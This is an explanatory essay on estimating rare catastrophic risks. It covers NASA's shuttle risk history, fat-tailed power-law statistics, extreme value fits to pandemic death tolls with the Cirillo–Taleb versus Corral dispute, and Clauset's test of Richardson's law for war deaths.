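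The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked, "How could NASA have missed the foam signal?" It examined the organisation as well as the hardware, and blamed blind spots that had left the shuttle program with a short-sighted view of risk. The foam is a less clear-cut case than the O-rings in one respect, because most of the earlier damage was to tiles, while the part that failed was a carbon panel on the wing. The earlier strikes were good evidence that debris could destroy an orbiter, but they did not show where the fatal damage would occur.

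### Why near misses reassure people

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and called what she found the "normalization of deviance". When O-ring damage first appeared, engineers recognised it as a departure from the design. They investigated, found reasons to consider it acceptable, and flew again. After the flight succeeded, they came to expect that amount of damage, and they had to widen their definition of acceptable only slightly to include the next, slightly worse case. On Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with a crew, because following NASA's procedures was enough to make each departure the new baseline.

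Feynman was harder on the managers, accusing them of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he described much the same drift in the certification of the main engines. Engineers originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. The rule was later applied to parts instead of complete engines, and then the factor of two was dropped. NASA eventually certified one set of turbine blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which a test had already found cracks.

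The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA's certifiers proposed to count only a broken one, arguing that cracks grow slowly and inspectors would find them in time. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks became a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. Feynman admitted that the certifiers might be right, but objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough.

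NASA handled the shuttle's software differently. A separate group tested every new version as if it were a hostile customer, and treated any error it found as serious, even if it had harmed nobody. Feynman counted only about six such errors in the program's history and thought the system excellent. NASA was therefore capable of treating a near miss as a failure. But in 1986 some managers were suggesting that it cut back on these tests because they had gone so well.

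The same tendency appears in experiments. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because people judge them as successes, even though chance helped to avert failure. In their second experiment, they gave all participants the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who know about near misses tend to feel safer, even with the same information about failure rates. Later experiments with business students and NASA managers suggest a partial remedy, as people examined near misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability or the importance of the project.

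Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified. The risk of disaster is the chance that a dangerous fault appears, multiplied by the chance that the fault leads to disaster. Each near miss is evidence that the fault is more likely to appear than people thought, but less likely to lead to disaster. A pilot who already expects frequent engine trouble, and finds that the backup engine copes every time, has good reason to feel somewhat safer. The shuttle's designers, however, had expected no erosion of the O-rings and no serious damage from foam. When both kept happening, the chance of a dangerous fault rose from almost nothing to something substantial, and a few lucky outcomes could not lower the chance of a fault leading to disaster enough to compensate.

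### NASA's later estimate

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final risk model, which included everything the agency had learned in thirty years, to calculate what the risk had been at important points in the program. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling steadily as people used the machine and fixed its faults, which is what engineers often assume. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and it fell substantially only after events such as the two disasters made them obvious.

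Published estimates of the risk on the early flights differ. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's result as 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeats the figures from a *Florida Today* article about NASA's study: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. On the newspaper's figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%.

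Benjamin and colleagues also report that the redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. They do not say that the new process caused the strike that destroyed Columbia. Changes after the Columbia disaster reduced the risk by about 35%. A follow-up by NASA, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), traces other increases to an engine upgrade with unintended effects, the disabling of the ejection seats, and decisions that gave up safety margin for performance. A count of successful flights would not have shown any of these increases.

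All these figures are estimates from a model whose makers knew about both accidents. The newspaper's figures imply about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA had one. If those figures were right, the chance of one loss or none would have been about 25%, so the actual record is consistent with the estimate but is only weak evidence for it. The overall count is also weak evidence. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues note in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But if the risk had fallen from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 85, the average over the whole program should have been higher than 1 in 85, and two losses are too few to show by how much.

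Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the early risk a careful analysis would have missed. They replaced the early probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure in Hamlin's model with much lower present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The true risk was about five times the altered model's estimate just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight.

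The factor of five may be too high for Challenger. The replacement values describe boosters that NASA had already redesigned, so the calculation assumes that analysts in 1985 would have thought the old joints were about as good as the new ones. Analysts who had looked at the erosion would have had reason to think the old joints were worse. But they would probably still have missed much of the danger from foam, which accounts for part of the gap.

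If the true risk was about 1 in 10 and a detailed assessment in 1985 would have understated it by a factor of five, that assessment would have produced a figure of about 1 in 50. Among the early analyses that Benjamin and colleagues plot against Hamlin's results, one put the risk at 1 in 35 and another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The dangers that analysts failed to appreciate account for a factor of about five, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

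John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, told *Florida Today* that NASA now understood the real risk of the early flights, and said, "But there was no way to know at the time." That is fair if he meant a risk of 1 in 10, which 24 successful flights made look unlikely. But NASA could have distinguished a risk of 1 in 100,000 from something like 1 in 50, because its engineers had been removing eroded O-rings from the boosters since 1981.

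## Why averages mislead when the largest event dominates

Each shuttle disaster killed seven people, so NASA only had to estimate how often one would happen. Earthquakes, epidemics and wars vary enormously in size, and their average death toll can depend mostly on events so rare that the record contains none of them.

### The tail index

Under a power law, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

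P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest size to which the law applies and a is the tail index. A smaller a means a fatter tail. Many papers instead give the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates tails from the largest observations, uses ξ = 1/a. A tail index of 1.1 is therefore the same as a density exponent of 2.1 or a ξ of about 0.91.

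Suppose the damage from a type of disaster follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.1. This index is realistic, because Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimated 1.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003.

We can find the mean by sorting the disasters into groups by size (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) and adding up what each group contributes. Disasters in each group are twice as large as those in the group before but about 2.14 times as rare, so each group contributes about 93% as much as the one before. These shrinking contributions add up to a finite mean, a/(a − 1), which is 11. But they shrink so slowly that the first ten groups, which cover disasters up to a size of about 1,000, contribute only half of it. The other half comes from larger disasters, which are about one in 2,000 of the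 total. About 95% of records of 100 disasters contain none of these.

If a is 1 or less, each group adds at least as much as the one before, and the mean is infinite. The variance measures spread by averaging squared distances from the mean. Doubling a size quadruples its square, so the variance is infinite if a is 2 or less. The usual margin of error for an average depends on the variance, so it fails in the example even though the mean is finite.

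### What "underestimated" means

If many observers each record 100 of these disasters and calculate the average, the mean of their averages will be the true figure, 11, so in that sense the method is unbiased. But the 95% of observers who see no disaster above 1,000 will get about 5.5 on average, half the true figure, while the other 5% will get about 118. A single disaster of 1,000 adds 10 to the average of 100 disasters.

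About nine in ten of these records have an average below the true mean, compared with about half for something like height. So the claim that records systematically underestimate fat-tailed harm should mean that most single records give too low a figure and a few give one far too high. Estimates of frequency err in the same way. Most observers would put the rate of disasters above 1,000 at zero, and an observer who happened to see one such disaster would put it at one in 100, which is twenty times too high.

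The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a long enough record will approach the true mean, if there is one, but with fat tails it can do so very slowly. Halving the typical error takes four times as much data when tails are thin, and about 2,000 times as much when the tail index is 1.1. In the table, "typical" means the median across many records.

| Disasters in the record | Typical average (true mean 11) | Typical largest disaster | Its share of the total |
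|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 90 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 6,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.4 | 400,000 | 5% |

Taleb makes a similar comparison for a power law that follows the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth (a is about 1.16). It takes at least 100 billion observations to estimate its mean as accurately as the mean of a bell curve can be estimated from 30.

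The table's last column is the basis of the maximum-to-sum check, which divides the largest observation by the total and tracks the ratio as the record grows. If the mean is finite, the ratio must eventually approach zero. Among 100 people, the tallest accounts for little more than 1% of the combined height, so a share of 18% is a clear warning. The same check applies to the variance once every observation is squared. In the example, the largest square remains roughly half the total however long the record gets, because the variance is infinite. A low ratio is less informative, since the disaster that would raise it may not have happened yet.

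### Infinite means in a finite world

When the mean is infinite, there is no true average to underestimate. Any record still has an average, but Newman explains that it can vary enormously from one record to the next, so one record's average is little help in predicting another's. The average also tends to rise as the record gets longer.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published tail indices for catastrophe losses. Many are below 1, including about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyberattacks and computer failures. Estimates for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), infinite-mean models fit such data better overall, but nobody can be sure that such a model generated the data.

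The true mean of any real loss is finite, because a storm can't destroy more than everything that exists. But the mean depends on where that ceiling is, and Cirillo and Taleb, in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), point out that if the ceiling is far above anything observed, data from a bounded tail look just like data from an unbounded one. With a minimum loss of 1 and a tail index of 0.7, a ceiling of one million gives a mean of about 145, and a ceiling of one billion gives about 1,170. Only about one event in 16,000 is larger than a million, so an ordinary record would not show which ceiling was right.

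### Why a calm can look like a trend

Suppose a disaster larger than 1,000 has just happened in the example, and people respond with a safety law that has no effect. There is a 95% chance that none of the next 100 disasters will be as large. Their average will probably be around 5, far below the average for any short period that includes the large disaster, so people will naturally credit the law.

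By the rule of three, it would take about 6,000 disasters without one above 1,000 to exclude the old rate at the usual 95% level. For an event that happens once a century on average, it would take three centuries without one. A much shorter gap is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Comparing a short modern record with a much longer old one can also make the past look more dangerous when nothing has changed, because the typical average rises with the length of the record.

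### Where fat tails come from

In a model by Reed and Hughes that Newman describes, a quantity that grows exponentially and stops at a random moment has a power-law distribution of final sizes. If the quantity grows at a continuous rate g and has a constant chance s per unit of time of stopping, it exceeds size x only if it keeps growing for a time of ln(x)/g. This has probability e^(−s × ln(x)/g), which equals x^(−s/g), so the tail index is s/g. An outbreak that grows at 10% a week and dies out at a rate of 11% a week would have a tail index of 1.1. If weaker controls reduced the rate of dying out to 9%, the index would be 0.9, and the mean would be infinite if the outbreak could never run out of people to infect.

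Contagion matters so much in Taleb's argument because each new infection makes others more likely. People who drown in their baths, by contrast, do so independently of one another, so the yearly total stays close to its average.

Cascades can produce the same pattern. Suppose each failed power line overloads, on average, exactly one other. The number of lines about to fail then rises and falls at random until it reaches zero and the blackout stops spreading. Newman shows that the time such a random walk takes to return to zero has a tail index of 1/2, so the mean time is infinite. But if each failure causes slightly less than one more on average, the power law holds only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, blackouts become exponentially rare, a pattern called a power law with a cut-off.

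According to Newman's survey *Complex Systems* (2011), power laws probably arise from several mechanisms, not the single one physicists once hoped for, and there is no unified theory of them. A plausible mechanism is some reason to expect a fat tail, but small changes in its details can alter the tail completely. For example, if random growth repeatedly multiplies a quantity and stops after a fixed time rather than at a random moment, the result is usually a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

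### Power laws and their imitators

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve, but the curve can be too gentle to notice in a small sample. In simulations for *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), the 100 largest values from a lognormal sample passed a test for a power law in 90% of runs, and even the 500 largest passed in half.

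In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested their methods on artificial data, some of it from a lognormal distribution with a mean of about 10, close to the 11 of the Pareto example. In that lognormal, half the total comes from events larger than 74, and about 90% of records of 100 events contain at least one of them. In the Pareto example, 5% of such records contain any of the large events that make up half the total. Yet with 100 observations or fewer, Clauset and colleagues' tests could not reliably tell the two kinds of distribution apart.

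They then examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, from word counts to wars. For each one, they chose the point where the tail seemed to begin, fitted a power law above it, and generated thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted law. They rejected the power law if a tenth or fewer of the artificial data sets fitted as badly as the real data. Seven data sets failed, including earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of rich Americans, and 17 passed.

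A data set could pass the test even if another distribution described it better, so they also compared the power law with alternatives. They could rule out the lognormal in only one case, the sizes of files sent over the web. They judged support for a pure power law to be good for one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, and moderate for ten, meaning that other distributions were also plausible. Another ten supported a power law only with a cut-off, and three did not support one at all. Their results for hazards were as follows.

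| Hazard | Events in the tail | Tail index of the pure power law | Support for a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts | 59 | 1.3 | Moderate |
| Wars | 70 | 0.7 | Moderate |
| Forest fires | 521 | 1.2 | Only with a cut-off |
| Terrorist attacks | 547 | 1.4 | Moderate |
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 0.8 | Only with a cut-off |
| California earthquakes | 11,697 | 0.6 | Only with a cut-off |

The two hazards with the fewest events, blackouts (59) and wars (70), show no clear cut-off, but the samples may be too small to reveal one.

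The economist Robin Hanson read these results as "resounding support for power laws". In *Rah Power Laws*, he noted that only three of the data sets had less than moderate support, and that no specific alternative did significantly better in those three. He took the low indices for wars, earthquakes and solar flares as a sign that people should worry most about these.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the three who ran the tests, replied in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) that Hanson's worry depended on the part of the curve that the data supported least. Enormous events are far rarer under lognormals and power laws with cut-offs than under pure power laws. He wrote that people who extrapolate from a supposed power law to a disaster that kills most of humanity "don't really have empirical evidence" for their scenarios.

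In the Pareto example, a cut-off that multiplies the density by e^(−x/1,000) reduces it by only about 10% at a size of 100 but by a factor of about 22,000 at a size of 10,000. The mean drops from 11 to about 5.1. A typical record of 100 disasters has an average of about 5, which is less than half the true mean if the power law continues and almost exactly right if the cut-off exists. Such a record could hardly show which is the case, because so few of its disasters come anywhere near 1,000.

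Shalizi's point is strong for fires, flares and earthquakes, where the data clearly favour a cut-off, but weaker for wars. He says lognormals fitted the war data better than a power law did, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Some advantage was also to be expected. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), a study of the sizes of Bitcoin holdings, explains that the lognormal family includes the power law as a limiting case, so the best lognormal can never fit the same data worse. Shalizi put wars in the "moderate" category and said the data would neither contradict nor support someone who had other reasons to prefer a power law.

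Hanson accepted the point about cut-offs, calling it good news, and agreed that it reduced worst-case fears. How much it should reduce them depends on where the cut-off lies, because a high one would still allow disasters large enough to destroy a city.

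## Estimating the tail of pandemic deaths with extreme value theory

In April 2020, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied extreme value theory to epidemics by fitting a curve to the largest known ones and extending it. It listed 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which then had 133,500 deaths.

The average toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39% of all the deaths on the list. By the maximum-to-sum check, a share that large is a strong sign that the average is unreliable. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS together account for 82% of the deaths.

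### Choosing a threshold

The method relies on a theorem showing that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore study the largest epidemics without knowing how the sizes of ordinary ones are distributed.

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. A threshold that is too low makes the fit depend on small epidemics that may follow a different pattern, and one that is too high leaves too few epidemics to fit. Cirillo and Taleb used graphs and goodness-of-fit tests to choose a threshold of about 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics.

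The Hill estimator, a simpler tool, shows how much the choice of cutoff can matter. It takes the largest events, divides the size of each by that of the smallest among them, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. For an exact power law, this average estimates ξ, or 1/a. The estimator gives a tail index a of about 0.4 for the 25 largest epidemics on the list and about 1.0 for the five largest.

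### Fitting the curve

The generalized Pareto distribution allows the curve to bend just above the threshold before it settles into a power law. If an epidemic has already passed the threshold u, the chance that its toll X exceeds some larger number x is

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets how fat the tail is. If ξ is positive, the curve is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ when x is far above u. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

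Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and β at about 1.17 million deaths. The tail index, 1/ξ, is therefore about 0.62. With these values, an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has a 19% chance of killing more than 10 million, and five of the 25 did. It has about a 5% chance of killing more than 100 million, and one of the 25 did. It also has about a 1% chance of killing more than a billion, a probability that can't be estimated from past frequencies alone because no recorded epidemic has killed that many people.

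The standard error is large, and a rough 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.6 to 2.6, which corresponds to a tail index between about 0.4 and 1.7. A tail index above 1 would allow a finite mean, and Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could lead to that result. The variance would still be infinite across the whole range, so the average of past tolls would remain a poor guide.

They also tested the estimate against errors in the historical figures. They made 10,000 copies of the data, changing every toll at random by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 in all of them. It also stayed above 1 when they deleted one to seven epidemics at random. These tests show that the result doesn't depend on the exact toll of any one plague, but they give little evidence about whether another 2,500 years of epidemics would have produced the same answer. The standard error measures that uncertainty.

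### A ceiling on deaths

A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean, but no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by converting each toll into a "dual" number that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Y is the actual toll, L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world's population, which they took as 7.7 billion. The conversion changes tolls far below H very little, so the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. A toll of 7 billion would become about 18.5 billion, and as Y approaches H, the dual number Z grows without limit. They fitted the curve to the dual numbers, where an unbounded tail makes sense, and then converted the result back into deaths.

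The mean is then finite. They call it the "shadow mean" because it includes possible disasters that are not in the data. For epidemics above the threshold, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. With smaller epidemics included, the overall mean is 7 million, compared with a sample mean of 4.9 million.

These figures look too low for the fitted curve. With the published values of ξ and β, the mean above the threshold is about 57 million. The formula gives roughly 20 million only if one replaces β with a smaller scale that the paper derives for the whole list. But then 20 million would be the mean for all epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, about four times the sample mean.

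Either way, the correction depends on epidemics unlike any on record. About 70% of the 57 million comes from epidemics that would kill more than a billion people. The curve gives an epidemic above the threshold about a 1 in 500 chance of killing 7 billion. That estimate comes from extending the pattern of 25 past epidemics to a death toll 50 times that of the worst one, without using any information about viruses or bacteria.

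### A lognormal fits as well

The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same list in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a lognormal distribution, cut off below 1,000 deaths, fits all 72 epidemics well, but a pure power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths.

Corral then simulated lists of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal and ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on them. The results looked just like those for the real list. The maximum-to-sum ratios did not approach zero either, because 72 events are too few for them to do so when the lognormal is this wide.

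A formal comparison gave a similar result. The lognormal did not fit the 21 largest epidemics significantly better than a power law, but it fit significantly better when smaller ones were included. The result for the largest 21 does not show that the very top follows a power law, because a power law also did as well as the lognormal for the largest epidemics in Corral's simulated lists, 23 of them on average, and those lists were drawn entirely from a lognormal.

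The estimated tail index also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 364,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce such a drift, but a power law normally would not. Corral adds that the Hill estimator assumes a power law, so it cannot detect a thinner tail. This objection applies less to the generalized Pareto fit, which could have given a ξ of zero but gave an estimate three standard errors above it. However, a sufficiently wide lognormal can also produce a high ξ in a small sample.

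Corral's analysis removes the evidence for a true power law and for an infinite mean. It weakens the practical warning much less, as a comparison of the two fitted curves shows. The percentages are chances for an epidemic that has already killed 200,000 people.

| Deaths exceed | Observed among the 25 | Cirillo and Taleb's curve | Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 19% | 18% |
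| 100 million | 4% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. This lognormal is so wide that it falls more slowly than a power law with an index of 1 until the toll reaches several billion, so most of the difference appears only at tolls larger than the world's population. Corral calculated that, under the lognormal, epidemics that kill at least a million people would kill an average of about 109 million. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million killed an average of 21 million. Corral thought 109 million was exaggerated, but concluded that the risks from a lognormal tail "can be enormous".

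### What is missing from the list

Both curves depend on the same list, which has large gaps. It contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but 11 epidemics since 2008. Corral found that it omits ten epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people.

The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, with Cripps and Tanner, made the same complaint more forcefully in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), calling the list a sample with "astounding selection bias". They noted that the list's first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, which it dates from 1920, and estimated that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths were missing from the historical record.

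Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that leaving out small outbreaks is not a flaw, because extreme value theory is meant for studying extremes. They also drew random samples of 30 epidemics from the 72 and found similar tail indices each time.

The first reply is right about missing outbreaks that killed a few dozen people, since these don't affect the shape of the curve above 200,000 deaths, but it doesn't cover missing epidemics that killed 300,000 or 500,000. If historians were more likely to record a plague that killed 20 million than one that killed 300,000, the list has too few moderate epidemics and the tail looks fatter than it is. Drawing random subsets of the list can't reveal this, because every subset has the same gap.

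The entry for COVID-19, the newest on the list, was out of date within two years. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which would move COVID-19 from below the threshold to sixth place.

### The dispute over forecasting COVID-19

Taleb and Ioannidis were also arguing about what to do during the pandemic. In March 2020, Ioannidis warned in the health publication STAT that governments were making decisions without reliable data. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), its organisers invited both men to publish their views simultaneously in June and then reply to each other in a journal.

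Ioannidis and colleagues argued that the forecasts had failed, mostly by being too high. Officials in New York had planned for up to 140,000 hospital beds, but about 18,600 people were in hospital with the virus in early April, when intensive-care use first fell. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis's own estimate had been too low. In April he had estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, but about 116,000 people had died by late June. He published a "fool's confession" about this error alongside the criticism of others.

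Taleb and colleagues thought the forecasters and their critics were both wrong to rely on a single number, which gives almost no information about a quantity with such a fat tail. Part of their argument was that small, ordinary errors in the growth rate have larger effects over time. If an outbreak has killed 100 people and deaths grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, the total after 60 days is about 40,000. At 12% a day, it is about 134,000, more than three times as many. They added that people who hear a frightening forecast change their behaviour, so a low toll afterwards doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

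Ioannidis and colleagues replied that no serious modeller summarises a skewed distribution with one number, and that modellers should forecast the whole distribution instead. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

Later evaluations support Gelman on the second point. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three large waves, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same.

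Both sides rejected point forecasts but still disagreed, mainly about how long the history of other epidemics should guide the response to this one. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" measures while little was known about a virus, but wanted governments to drop extreme scenarios once data made them implausible. They also called for equally extreme estimates of the harm from lockdowns, citing a projection of 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025. Taleb and colleagues held that the properties of the tail stay the same however much people learn about the disease.

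Before anyone knows how deadly a new virus is, the record of past epidemics is a reasonable guide, and it gives good grounds for alarm. But if doctors establish that the virus kills fewer than one in 100 of the people it infects, it cannot kill more than about 77 million in a population of 7.7 billion, even if everyone catches it once. A curve fitted to past epidemics that still gave it a chance of killing a billion would be wrong for that virus. Taleb and colleagues point out that viruses mutate, which is a reason to keep some chance of a worse toll but not to ignore the measured fatality rate.

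### How often to expect another pandemic

Cirillo and Taleb's curve describes how bad a large epidemic may become, but not how often one begins. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated both in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments might have changed the outcome. Of the 395, 182 had a known death toll. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population.

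A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the intensities has a ξ of 1.40, or a tail index of about 0.71. This is close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, but the two indices describe different quantities, and the two lists of epidemics overlap substantially.

Marani and colleagues assumed that this distribution of intensities never changes, but let the number of epidemics per year vary, because it had varied ninefold. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would happen once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics at that time, and once in 400 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019.

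Their best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That figure is for an uncontrolled COVID-19 with eight times as many deaths as were observed, which they expect once in 209 years. They expect a pandemic of the observed intensity once in 59 years, which implies about an 82% chance of at least one in a century. They also warn that new diseases may soon emerge three times as often, which would raise the 38% to 76%.

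The published margins of error are narrow (55 to 64 years for the observed intensity). Marani and colleagues calculated them by varying the historical tolls by up to 50%, so they don't cover the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. A reader who had processed the same data differently reported, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, that a power law with a cut-off fit well. That curve makes the most extreme pandemics much less likely.

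Other researchers simulate pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report, describes how Madhav and colleagues used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of ways a respiratory pandemic could start and spread. Their chapter, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3%. Marani and colleagues estimate about 1.7% for COVID-19's observed intensity, so the two methods roughly agree for pandemics of a size that has already happened.

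The Center for Global Development's summary of the simulations gives an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory epidemics, far more than in a typical year. Unlike a list of past plagues, a simulation can account for modern travel and medicine. But it includes only the kinds of pathogen its makers chose, which in this case were influenza and coronaviruses for respiratory disease. Madhav and colleagues therefore think their estimate is probably a lower bound.

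### When the process changes

Extending a curve beyond the worst epidemic on record makes sense only if future epidemics come from the same process as past ones. Corral sketches a mechanism that could produce a stable power law, much like the cascade of failing power lines. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, an outbreak can grow until people react and bring that average down towards one. When the average is close to one, a simple model again gives a tail index of 1/2, well within the error of Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. In this account, the shape of the tail depends partly on how people respond, and fourteenth-century responses to plague had little in common with a vaccination campaign.

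Medicine and sanitation have probably made the historical record too pessimistic in some respects, while air travel and larger populations have made it too optimistic in others. Yaneer Bar-Yam, who wrote the 2020 paper on point forecasts with Taleb and Cirillo, had earlier studied a model in which increasing long-distance transport eventually makes global extinction certain. In a footnote to their paper, the three use that model to argue that past intervals between pandemics are "inadequate descriptors of current risk". If they are right, the same doubt applies to the tail that Cirillo and Taleb estimated from 72 epidemics, nearly half of which began before 1800. A pathogen designed to spread and kill would differ even more from anything on their list, and no choice of threshold or curve would correct for that.

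## War deaths and the step from observed wars to extinction

For the last two centuries, wars have been better recorded than epidemics, because governments count their dead soldiers and usually announce when a war begins. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, used such records to argue that wars between states from 1820 to 1945 began at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes followed a power law. The claim about sizes became known as Richardson's law.

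*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that the power law puts common small wars and rare catastrophic ones on the same curve. If the law holds, we can learn something from ordinary wars about a war far larger than any on record. Several people have used the law to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone.

### Clauset's test of the law

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests both claims with modern methods and almost sixty more years of data. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, used a standard list of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, not counting civilians. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The median war killed about 8,000 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

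The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its density exponent is 1.53 (standard error 0.07), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. With that index, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls by only about 30% when the size doubles. The fit is good, since 78% of artificial data sets drawn from the fitted curve matched it worse than the real wars did. The timing of the wars was also consistent with a constant rate.

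Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War. The single best-fitting curve gives about 37%. Clauset's estimate is higher because it averages over many curves, each fitted to a random resampling of the wars, and the curves with fatter tails raise the average more than those with thinner tails lower it.

It is strange that such a simple model works for a period in which the number of states grew almost tenfold and weapons changed radically. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation". The model may work by coincidence, because Europe became peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so the world total changed little.

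### The dispute over the long peace

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of almost every kind has declined over the centuries. This decline includes the "long peace", the relative absence of large wars between states since 1945, which Pinker credits partly to democracy, trade and international organisations. Much of the case concerns risk per person. Morris (2012) writes in *Evolution of War* that the world's population has grown so quickly that the risk of dying violently has fallen despite spikes of killing such as the world wars.

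Clauset asked whether the long peace could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the list. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. Clauset then kept the dates of all 95 wars but redrew their sizes at random from the list. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

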